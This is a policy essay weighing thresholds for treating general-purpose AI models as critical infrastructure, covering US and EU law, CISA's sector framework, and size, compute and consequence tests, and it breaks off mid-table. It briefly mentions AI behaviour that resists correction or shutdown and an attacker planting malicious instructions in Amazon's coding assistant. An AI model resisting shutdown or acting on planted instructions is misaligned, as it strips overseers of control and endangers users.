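# Thresholds for treating general-purpose AI models as critical infrastructure

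## What does critical infrastructure law do, and what must a threshold decide?

Critical infrastructure law protects systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power grids, water supplies and payment networks. Some of the organisations that run these systems now use general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products. If a legislature extends the law to the most important of these models, a regulator needs a test, called a threshold, to decide which models the law covers. That decision matters to the provider, the company that offers a model or a service built on it, and to the operator, an organisation such as a hospital, bank or utility that runs an essential service and may depend on the model.

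### The American definition

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress wrote the definition of critical infrastructure that US law still uses. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section (42 U.S.C. 5195c) defines it as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual," that are "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economic security, or the health or safety of the public.

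The definition rests mainly on two phrases, neither of which sets a numerical threshold. "So vital" concerns dependence, meaning who uses the asset, for what, and how badly they would fare without it. "Debilitating impact" sets the scale of the harm. The damage has to weaken the country, so a failure that only annoys customers or bankrupts one firm does not qualify. The word "virtual" means that software can qualify, and the definition has no criteria for how large, expensive or advanced an asset must be.

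The phrase "incapacity or destruction" fits AI less well because it describes loss, and a model can also fail by staying online and giving wrong answers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates this field for the federal government, later chose broader words. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), CISA drew up 55 "national critical functions" soon after its founding in 2018 and defined them by the effects of their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". A lawyer could argue that a model whose answers nobody can trust is already incapacitated, but a legislature drafting for AI would do better to name corruption explicitly.

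The 2001 definition directs officials towards particular assets to guard, while CISA's list names functions that many assets support together. Under this newer approach, planners build in spare capacity so that losing any one component matters less. For an AI model, that would mean checking whether a hospital could carry on without it, and perhaps paying for a fallback.

### What coverage brings

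In the United States, the critical infrastructure label alone imposes few duties. The government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency, and relies mostly on voluntary partnership with the companies that own the assets. Binding duties come from statutes and regulators and vary by sector.

Pipeline regulation shows how such duties arise. The Transportation Security Administration had the power to regulate pipeline operators for years but preferred to cooperate with them. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The agency responded with binding directives that required operators to report cybersecurity incidents, name a coordinator to deal with the government, and hand over the results of risk assessments. Other sectors have inspection. For example, CISA inspectors enforced anti-terrorism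 standards at chemical plants until the programme lapsed in July 2023, after which they could only offer help.

A general duty to report cyber incidents is not yet in force. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, covered organisations would have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending in November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

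Coverage also has benefits. CISA offers infrastructure companies free vulnerability scanning, intrusion monitoring and visits from security advisers, and a separate programme keeps the weaknesses they disclose confidential. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability when they exchange threat information with each other and with the government. This help depends on political decisions. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that associations of infrastructure operators were asking Congress to renew the 2015 act for ten more years. The Department of Homeland Security abolished the main framework for confidential talks between industry and government in March 2025. Eighteen months later, CISA was still setting up a new structure for working with industry, according to *CISA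 is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

How strict a threshold should be depends partly on the duties and benefits attached to it. Threat warnings place little burden on the recipient, so an authority can send them widely. Inspections and security mandates are much more burdensome, which is a reason to confine them to the models that matter most. US practice already follows this pattern to some extent. One federal mapping database used by emergency planners includes truck driving schools and cruise ship terminals, which does no harm because being listed gives an asset no special legal status. A single threshold for all duties and benefits would probably be too loose for some or too strict for others.

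### Two routes into coverage

Under an automatic rule, the law covers every organisation that meets a stated test, without an official deciding on each one. CISA's 2024 proposal for incident reporting works mainly this way. An organisation identifies the sector that best fits its business, then checks whether its revenue or number of employees exceeds a limit. Some sectors have further criteria. CISA reasoned that attackers are more likely to target large organisations and that attacks on them do more damage. The proposal could cover a company that owns nothing critical under the 2001 definition.

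The other route is designation, a decision by an authority that a named entity, or a whole sector, falls under a law. A 2007 statute required the Secretary of Homeland Security to keep a classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the nation or a region. In May 2021 the list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top tier. In April 2024 President Biden ordered a further list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure could set off cascading harm across the country. The order left the method to the agencies. President Trump put the order under review in March 2025.

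Designation can take account of facts that no formula captures, but the authority has to find them. This proved hard with the classified list. Several states told federal auditors that they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed, and some stopped nominating assets. CISA and others told the auditors that the results were of little use. An automatic rule spares the authority most of this work but relies on companies to classify themselves correctly.

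### Protecting a service, and protecting people from a model

Critical infrastructure law exists to keep services running. The U.S. Code makes it national policy that any disruption be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and as harmless as possible to the economy, public services and security.

Frontier AI law, by contrast, protects people from what the most capable models can do. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and ties its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The dangers listed in that paper include help with making biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. A model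 can pose these dangers even if very few people use it.

One way to tell the purposes apart is to imagine switching the model off, which would be a remedy if the worry is a dangerous capability but the harm itself if the worry is dependence.

A threshold designed for one purpose can therefore fail at the other. If an ageing model of modest ability sorted emergency calls in most of a country's dispatch centres, people could die within an hour of losing it, yet it might fall far below California's threshold. A new, exceptionally capable model available only to a few hundred testers would easily exceed that threshold, even though nobody's water or electricity would depend on it.

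The same model can also be trivial in one place and vital in another. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in essential services, contrasts a failure at a bank, where a customer might get a needless fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, where "the power might go out and pipes run dry". The bank example is mild, since a model that wrongly froze payments at many banks at once would do far more damage. The harm still depends on what the model is being used for, which cannot be determined from its technical description.

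The two purposes sometimes overlap. A model that is good at hacking could help someone take down a power grid, so frontier AI law can protect infrastructure too. That ability does not make the model infrastructure, any more than the ability to destroy a dam makes explosives infrastructure. Advocates sometimes conflate the two. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urges the president to make AI a critical infrastructure sector. It cites both the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the growing reliance of banks, utilities and government on AI. Reliance bears directly on the statutory definition. Hacking ability is mainly a reason for frontier AI law, though it also makes a model a more tempting target.

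### What there is to measure

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which Schwab and colleagues quote, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other companies can integrate into a variety of systems and applications. The definition also mentions that developers train these models on a large amount of data.

A model is only one part of the product people use. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between models and systems ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the design that determines how the parameters combine), while a system adds other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A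 regulator's list might therefore name a model when hospitals rely on a service that contains it.

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For most language models a simple approximation works well:

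training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The computer does about two (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, then about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) operations, or 6.3 × 10^24. This is somewhat below the 10^25 at which EU law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties.

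Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it. The parameters stay fixed, and the computer does only the prediction step, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, so it would have to process about 45 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. A popular service could reach that total and an obscure one never would, even if their models took the same compute to train. Operators depend on the running model, so if a provider's training computers failed, a hospital using last year's model would be unaffected as long as the service ran on other machines.

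### Rules, standards and the two kinds of error

A legal test can be written as a bright-line rule or as a standard. A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit, depends on a plain fact. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, states a general criterion that someone must apply with judgement. CISA's proposed limits on revenue and staff are bright-line rules, while the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure is a standard. A company can usually tell in advance whether a rule covers it, but it may have to wait for an official or a court to decide whether a standard does.

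Either kind of test can be over-inclusive, covering what the law has no reason to cover, or under-inclusive, missing what it has reason to cover. Standards can produce both errors, although people often associate these errors with rules because a number takes no account of circumstances. When the Department of Homeland Security began compiling a national database of critical assets, it relied on nominations from states and territories. The database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it came to include petting zoos and water parks. The department's inspector general could not be sure that the truly critical assets were in it. The nominators also disagreed about what counted as one asset. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as a single item, while New York City entered subway stations one by one.

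An overlong list does harm even where it imposes no duties, because officials can no longer use it to decide where to put their effort. Moteff, Copeland and Fischer (2003) warned Congress in *Critical Infrastructures* that a fluid definition could complicate policy and that a growing list would force the government to prioritise. An issue brief from Auburn (2025) argued that the United States had weakened the term's strategic value by widening it for thirty years.

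Under-inclusion is harder to see before something breaks. The Congressional Research Service describes a fire in January 2019 at a small pumping station on Michigan's natural gas network. The fire threatened the state's gas distribution system on the coldest day of the year. The governor pleaded with residents to turn down their thermostats, and carmakers temporarily shut down production. A rule that counted only large stations would have missed this one, but a rule based on company size would probably have caught it, since the station's owner was a major utility. Whether a rule makes this error depends on both the quantity it measures, such as size, and what it measures that quantity for, such as a station or a company. The same will be true of AI.

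For general-purpose AI models there are three main candidates:

- A size threshold covers a model if it has more than a set number of parameters.
- A training compute threshold covers a model if training it took more than a set number of operations.
- A consequence test covers a model, or a service built on it, if its failure or corruption would do more than a stated amount of harm.

Size and training compute suit bright-line rules because a provider can calculate both before releasing a model. Harm takes more judgement to assess and depends on how people use the model after release. A legislature can still turn part of a consequence test into a bright-line rule, for instance by covering any model that more than a set number of hospitals depend on.

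## Do AI models need a critical infrastructure designation of their own?

No government appears to have designated general-purpose AI models as critical infrastructure in their own right by early December 2026, although some governments keep their lists secret. Infrastructure law already covers many companies that provide these models, usually because they also run a cloud service. The case for a separate designation therefore depends on what existing law does not cover.

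### What European law covers

The main European law on the security of essential services is the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which member states implement through national laws. It lists 18 sectors, including energy, banking, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and names the types of organisation it covers in each. It automatically covers most organisations of those types once they are medium-sized, meaning they have at least 50 staff, or an annual turnover and a balance sheet total that both exceed €10 million.

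Covered organisations must manage the risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers. They must send the authorities a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For the most important organisations, fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The directive does not list AI developers as a type of organisation, so its reach depends on how a company delivers its model.

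| What the company does | Likely position under NIS2 |
|---|---|
| Runs a model that customers use over the internet | NIS2 probably covers it as a cloud computing service, a category that includes software as a service |
| Operates AI systems on behalf of business customers | NIS2 probably covers it as a managed service provider |
| Owns a data centre and uses it only for its own work | The data centre category leaves it out, because the preamble excludes in-house centres |
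| Publishes a model's parameters for others to download | No category fits this activity |

The largest commercial providers run hosted services and far exceed the size threshold, so NIS2 probably already covers their EU services. Downloadable models are the clearest gap. If fifty hospitals ran the same downloaded model on their own servers, the directive would cover the hospitals but not the developer. Each hospital would have to manage the risk alone, even though one flaw could affect all fifty.

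The size rule also does not account for how much anyone relies on the company. A firm with 60 staff and a little-used chatbot would be covered, while a firm with 30 staff whose model sorted ambulance calls could be left out. The directive partly corrects for this by covering smaller organisations of the listed types in some cases, such as when one is the country's only provider of an essential service or when its disruption could significantly affect public safety or health.

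In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amending NIS2, mainly to simplify compliance and to lighten supervision for a new category of "small mid-cap" companies. The amendments would extend the directive to digital identity wallets and undersea data cables, among other things, but not to AI models.

The EU's AI Act also mentions critical infrastructure, but in rules about how AI is used. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble gives the examples of a system that monitors water pressure and one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness.

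A model can be indispensable to a utility without falling into the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The Act's preamble describes a safety component as something that protects people or equipment but that the infrastructure does not need to function. A model that schedules a country's power stations might not fit that description, although the Act's formal definition is broader and could arguably cover it. The high-risk label also applies to a finished system with a particular purpose. If a water company and a recipe app used the same general-purpose model, only the water company's system could be high-risk, and the model itself would not become infrastructure.

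### Where AI sits among the American sectors

The 16 American critical infrastructure sectors are chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services, healthcare, information technology, nuclear power, transport, and water. AI has no sector of its own, but the information technology sector already includes companies that sell software and computing services, as AI companies do.

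Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expects infrastructure policy to one day cover at least the frontier models. He told CyberScoop in August 2026 that this could happen through a new sector or existing ones such as information technology (*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

CISA's proposed rule on incident reporting gives this argument some practical support. The leading AI companies far exceed its general size threshold, the federal limit for a small business. The rule would also cover companies of any size that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. If the final rule keeps these provisions, the largest AI providers would probably have to report incidents without any new designation.

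Officials can also single out part of a sector. In January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security made election systems a subsector of the government facilities sector instead of creating a seventeenth sector. In July 2026 the department introduced ANCHOR-CI, its new structure for working with industry. According to Hayden, ANCHOR-CI gives CISA's director authority to add individual companies to existing sectors.

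The information technology sector includes a very wide range of firms, however, and a company's membership in it does not mean that anyone has judged a particular model to be vital. Existing law lets the government place AI providers in a sector but provides no test for deciding which of them matter most.

### CISA's test for a new sector

Congress told the Department of Homeland Security in 2021 to review the list of sectors and recommend additions. CISA responded with a framework for deciding whether a group of industries should become a sector. As ARI summarises it, there are four conditions:

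1. The assets, systems or networks in the group provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disruption of the group would have debilitating effects on security, the economy, public health or safety.
3. Existing laws, policies and governance structures do not adequately manage the risks across the group.
4. The group would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

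The conditions apply to a whole sector. They do not help an official decide whether one model, or one company, is critical.

ARI applied the framework to AI in August 2026. It defined the AI sector as everything whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems, and divided it into four parts: models and the software and research behind them; the data centres and computers that run them; the design and manufacture of AI chips; and the platforms that deliver AI services to customers. Power lines and fibre-optic cables built specifically for AI also count as part of the sector.

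This definition has no minimum size or importance. It would cover a chip factory, the country's most widely used model and a start-up with a dozen customers. Making a chip and answering a doctor's question are not obviously the same function, though the energy sector is similarly mixed, with both oil wells and power lines.

ARI relies heavily on evidence of use to argue that disruption would be debilitating. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees, and 51% of state and local ones, used AI applications daily or several times a week. It also describes uses in military planning, drug reviews, fraud detection and grid maintenance. Frequent use does not show that serious harm would follow if the tools stopped working. Some of the examples also involve specialised systems. For instance, banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, which is little evidence that they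 depend on today's general-purpose models.

ARI's stronger argument is that many products rely on models from only a few companies, so one compromised model could spread a weakness to all of those products. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon's official coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from working. The attacker tampered with the product, not the model underneath it, so the case also suggests that a law covering only models would miss some of the danger.

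ARI contends that no authority manages AI's risks at the scale its integration requires. This claim is more convincing for continuity of service than for dangerous capabilities. California's frontier AI law already addresses catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but it does little to ensure that a hospital can keep operating when a model goes offline.

ARI argues for coordination because a company's defences stop at its own perimeter, while the government can see threats across the whole industry. Some of that coordination has started without a designation. In April 2026 a White House memorandum told agencies to share information with companies about foreign campaigns to copy American models by repeatedly querying them. CyberScoop reported in February 2026 that CISA had also discussed setting up an information-sharing centre for AI. AI would probably benefit from coordination, but it's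 less clear that this requires a new sector.

### What designation would trigger

ARI wants the president to create the sector through a national security memorandum. A lead federal agency would then work with the industry and other departments on security standards for AI infrastructure. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they legally can, and officials would identify its systemically important entities. The lead agency could also coordinate financing, faster building permits and the use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industrial production.

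Companies in a designated sector also gain access to federal services. CISA gives infrastructure companies free scanning and advice, and CyberScoop also lists cybersecurity software, tailored threat intelligence, and help with incident response and continuity planning. ARI proposes CISA as the lead agency, partly because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that span them.

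ARI expects the main binding duty to be incident reporting under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). CISA missed its October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule, which is still pending. According to Mascellino, many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the government had not published the draft final text. Nobody outside government could therefore say exactly which companies the rule would cover.

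Two features of the statute also limit what designation would achieve. First, CIRCIA refers to the sectors "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", which dates from 2013. Unless Congress amended that reference, a lawyer could dispute whether it covers a sector that a president created in 2026 or later. Second, the statute covers cyber incidents, meaning events that jeopardise a system or its information "without lawful authority". An outage caused by a provider's own faulty update would probably not qualify, even if hospitals relied on the model. NIS2 is broader because its definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker. Neither law clearly covers a model that stays online but gives bad answers because of a flaw in its training.

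### The objection that the category is already too large

The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, written in early 2024, argued that American infrastructure policy already covered almost everything. The paper mainly criticized proposed rules on the use of AI within infrastructure, but its argument applies equally to adding an AI sector.

The US government describes the chemical sector as including cosmetics, perfumes and vehicle paint. It describes the commercial facilities sector as including 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres, as well as casinos and the film industry. Three sectors, chemicals, commercial facilities and healthcare, account for more than half of US economic output, according to government documents. That total is rough because the same activity may count in more than one sector, but the list of sectors is clearly very broad.

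The Mercatus Center gives a sensible reason for the sectors' breadth. The government set them up after the September 11 attacks to share information, and a wide network helps officials notice threats. But when Congress attaches binding duties to the same sectors, as it did with CIRCIA, a bill meant to be narrow can end up regulating much of the economy. Officials then have too many companies to supervise and no clear priorities. Companies cannot tell whether a rule will apply to them and may delay investment until they know.

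For example, it discusses a 2023 bill from a group of senators led by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which would have set rules for AI with a significant effect on the "direct management and operation" of critical infrastructure. The transport sector includes ride-sharing, so the bill could have covered a driverless taxi as well as AI that runs a power grid.

ARI's proposal is open to the same criticism because it would add an industry that sells to all the other sectors, and its definition has no lower limit. ARI recommends that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology classify AI systems by how advanced they are, where and how people use them, and their potential effect on health, safety and security. This classification could become a threshold, but ARI gives no cut-off and doesn't explain how to weigh an advanced model that few people use against an older one that many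 hospitals need.

### Why space and the bioeconomy stayed off the list

The United States has recently considered two other candidates for designation and turned both down. CISA had proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology) under its four-part framework. In 2023 the think tank Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0 recommended designating space systems, noting that adversaries had attacked them, other sectors depended on them and they had unusual technical features.

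President Biden left space and the bioeconomy off the list of critical infrastructure sectors when he renewed it in April 2024. Senior officials said that space was already so much a part of "many different sectors" that a separate one did not make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough to merit a new sector".

ARI replies that AI differs from both. It attributes the refusals partly to existing regulation, since the Defense Department and the Federal Communications Commission already oversee parts of the space industry, and contends that AI has no comparable regulator. But the White House's stated reason for refusing space was that it was spread across other sectors. That reason applies at least as well to AI, and ARI's own main argument for a new sector is that AI is deeply embedded in finance, energy and government.

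ARI's answer on the bioeconomy is better. An attacker can corrupt a model by tampering with its training data, or steal its parameters and run a copy. Most existing sectors face different risks. This could justify special security rules for model developers, although those rules could also be made within the information technology sector.

The space industry has organised some of its own protection. Samuel Visner of the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the organisation had opened a watch centre in Colorado in 2023 to monitor threats to space systems, and had announced hubs in Australia, Canada, Japan and the UK (Visner, 2026). This is some evidence that an industry can share threat information without being designated a critical infrastructure sector, though a voluntary group cannot impose security standards on companies that don't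 want them.

Hayden, who took part in the debate over space, says a new designation is also hard to finish because every department has to agree on which agency will lead. Hayden predicts a similar contest over AI, where the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles under the Trump administration.

### Subsidy and surveillance

Some critics object to what the industry would gain from a designation. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reported in November 2026 that AI industry groups had spent months seeking a designation that would help companies and federal law enforcement exchange information about US citizens. Unnamed sources told The American Prospect, which published the article, that designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of individual critics of AI. The article also presents funding as a motive for the lobbying.

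ARI's own list of benefits supports the concern about subsidy, since it includes financing, faster permits and a larger federal role in protecting company assets. Some of that could be worth paying for if the public depended on the models. The same benefits would be harder to defend for companies that nobody needed in an emergency, especially because the leading AI developers can raise very large sums privately.

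The evidence on surveillance is weaker, since it rests on unnamed sources and concerns a programme that doesn't exist yet. ARI's paper recommends sharing intelligence about threats and does not propose monitoring critics. But states have used infrastructure protection against protesters before. After demonstrations against oil pipelines, states including Oklahoma and Louisiana raised the penalties for trespassing at pipelines and other listed facilities. Those state laws have their own lists, so a federal AI designation would not extend them automatically, but it could give legislators a reason to add data centres. It could also encourage companies to report protesters as security threats. A designation statute could reduce that danger by defining threat information narrowly and excluding lawful protest.

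### CISA's capacity and its acting director's view

CISA would have to take on the new sector after large cuts to its staff and budget. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and had not received initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. An industry source said the cuts and doubts about CISA's future made it harder for companies to know whom to contact with threat intelligence.

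CISA showed signs of recovery by September, when Geller reported that it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies. But in November, Geller found that public discussions of the president's new AI task force had left CISA out (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller, 2026). In this position, CISA might struggle to lead a sector as large as the one ARI describes.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, also disagrees with the idea behind the proposal. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, Andersen sees AI as a product of infrastructure. He considers the inputs that AI needs, such as data centres and communications networks, "probably critical". On this view, protecting those inputs is enough.

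That reasoning would also exclude electricity, which often depends on gas pipelines, and payment networks, which depend on telecommunications, yet the government treats both as critical. A service can rely on other infrastructure and still be essential. Protecting data centres also would not stop a model from learning from corrupted data, or a provider from sending a faulty update to every customer at once.

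Andersen's broader approach is easier to reconcile with a threshold. CISA is moving away from classifying whole industries and towards finding the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most damage. In March 2026 Andersen also said that working relationships, more than official designations, should guide which agency leads on a sector, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*. An agency with these priorities would have little use for a seventeenth sector, but it might want a short list of AI services that many essential operators rely on.

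### Placing duties on the use of AI

The Carnegie Endowment study by Pendleton and colleagues, published on December 3, 2026, focuses on how infrastructure organisations use AI. It applies lessons from earlier technologies to the adoption of AI in critical systems, and makes recommendations for federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations. The study compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, creating cyber threats they have struggled with ever since.

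The study's case for acting early is mainly that changing course becomes expensive once a utility has reorganised its work around a model. As AI replaces staff, there are also fewer people who can step in when it fails. A legislature that accepted this argument could require a water company to test a model before connecting it to its pumps, keep enough trained staff to run the pumps by hand, and practise doing so. The operator would have these duties whether it used a small specialised model or a famous general-purpose one.

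Some operators and security firms favour a similar emphasis. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), which drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argued that keeping physical operations running should be a central aim of AI security policy. It focuses mainly on attackers who use AI against industrial equipment, but a working manual fallback would help in either case.

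Placing duties on the operators that use AI models fits the purpose of infrastructure law, because an operator knows what would happen if its model stopped. It also avoids designating an entire industry. But each operator sees only its own situation. A hospital might sensibly name a second AI provider as its fallback without knowing that every other hospital in the region had chosen the same one. The hospital also cannot inspect how a provider trains its model, and a small utility has little power to demand better terms from a large AI company. A body that can see across sectors has to deal with these problems, and some duties have to fall on the provider.

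The two approaches are compatible. Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie study and used to head CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop in August that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would eventually be designated. He also warned against adding another sector and expecting it to work like the existing 16, which function very differently from one another.

### Which objections a narrow threshold would answer

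A law would answer most of the Mercatus objection if its duties applied only to the few models or services whose failure would seriously disrupt many essential operators. If a president designated the whole AI industry a critical infrastructure sector and left that threshold for later, any law that imposed duties by sector might apply to every company in the industry. Even a narrow threshold could leave companies uncertain if it were vague, so the law would have to say what evidence counts and who decides.

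A threshold would also weaken the objection that defeated the space proposal. Officials could count the operators that rely on a model across all 16 sectors, then add the model's provider to the information technology sector without creating a new sector. The departments would still have to decide which of them was in charge.

The effect on CISA's workload is harder to predict. Supervising five companies takes fewer people than supervising thousands, but finding the right five could take much expertise, as the states discovered when they tried to model the failure of complex systems for the classified list of assets. A number such as training compute would be much easier to apply, which is one reason a weakened agency might prefer it even if it measured the wrong thing.

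A narrow threshold could worsen the subsidy problem. Fewer companies would receive help, but they would probably be the largest, and customers might take designation as a sign that the government would never let those companies fail. The fear of surveillance would remain at any threshold unless there were limits on what companies and police may share about people.

Andersen's claim that AI is not itself infrastructure is partly empirical, and the government could use a consequence test to check that part. If operators could manage the loss of any one model, no model would qualify for designation. To apply the test, the government would need to know which models operators use and what they would do without them. Duties on use could provide that information if they required operators to record and report it.

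## Can the size of a model show that it is critical?

A size threshold is the simplest of the three candidates, and some laws and bills already use one to help define a general-purpose model. It is much less useful for deciding which of those models a country cannot do without.

### The case for counting parameters

A model's parameter count is a single number that stays fixed once training ends. If the provider has published the parameters, anyone can download and count them without the provider's training records or a forecast of how customers will use the model. Even a small company could therefore quickly find out whether the law covers it.

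The parameter count also affects how much hardware a model needs. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, too much for one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 such chips. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, notes that size therefore affects what providers charge and how fast their models respond.

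Although a model's size does not show whether anyone would need to replace it, size can help a regulator judge how hard replacing it would be. If a provider failed, a well-prepared hospital might run a small downloadable model on its own server, but few hospitals could do that with a trillion-parameter model.

### Where laws and bills use it

The best-known example is recital 98 of the EU's AI Act, in the explanatory text before the binding articles. It treats "models with at least a billion of parameters" as general-purpose if developers trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data. The Act also uses the number of parameters as one of several criteria for designating the most capable models.

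The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turned the recital into a test based mainly on training compute. Under the guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers use roughly that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. It preferred compute because one figure reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

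The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one with "at least tens of billions of parameters", but it set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations used in training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill that three members of the U.S. House introduced in March 2026, defines a foundation model as "generally" having at least a billion parameters. Its duties would apply only to companies whose models also meet at least one of four conditions: a high level of performance at dangerous tasks, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or more than 10^26 operations in training. The bill would let the Federal Trade Commission update the figures for users, downloads and compute, but not the parameter count.

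These texts use size to describe a broad class of models and other tests to identify the important ones. The American wording also lacks some of the clarity that makes a numerical threshold attractive. The developer of a 15-billion-parameter model could not be sure whether "tens of billions" included it, and the word "generally" means that a model with 900 million parameters could also be covered.

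Numerical tests of any kind are uncommon elsewhere. Of the 17 jurisdictions in which Schwab and colleagues found a definition of general-purpose AI or a similar class, 15 rely on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger and a power to designate models. The study did not cover the United States or China.

A draft law by Chinese scholars comes closest to using size as a test of importance. China has not enacted the draft, which was translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It defines "critical AI" to include foundation models that reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters and scale of use", but gives no figures. Developers of critical AI would have to assess its security risks every year and keep an emergency plan. The draft also covers AI applied to critical information infrastructure,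 whatever the size of the model.

### Models of equal size can have very different training

By the usual formula, training a model on ten times as much data takes ten times as much compute if the number of parameters stays the same. The Commission's guidelines include figures for eight real but unnamed models, one of which took more compute to train than a larger one. The larger model has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The smaller has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations.

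A threshold of a billion parameters would cover the first of these models but not the second, while the Commission's threshold of 10^23 operations would cover only the second. Even two models with about a billion parameters each, one for images and one for language, differed by a factor of 6.5 in training compute.

Companies have a commercial reason to train a small model for so long. They pay for training once but pay to run the model every time someone uses it, and a smaller model costs less to run. The more use a company expects, the more it can save by spending extra on training to get good performance from fewer parameters. Heavy use can therefore be a reason to make a model smaller, which is a problem for a law that treats size as a sign of importance.

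### Total and active parameters

For many recent models, "the number of parameters" can mean either the total or the much smaller number used to process each token. A traditional "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and passes the token only to the few with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a version that also has some shared experts, which process every token.

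A model's total parameter count includes every parameter, while its active count includes only those it uses for a given token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese-language survey, lists both for Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters in total but uses 32.6 billion for each token. It sends each token to 8 of its 384 experts.

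| Open-weight model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
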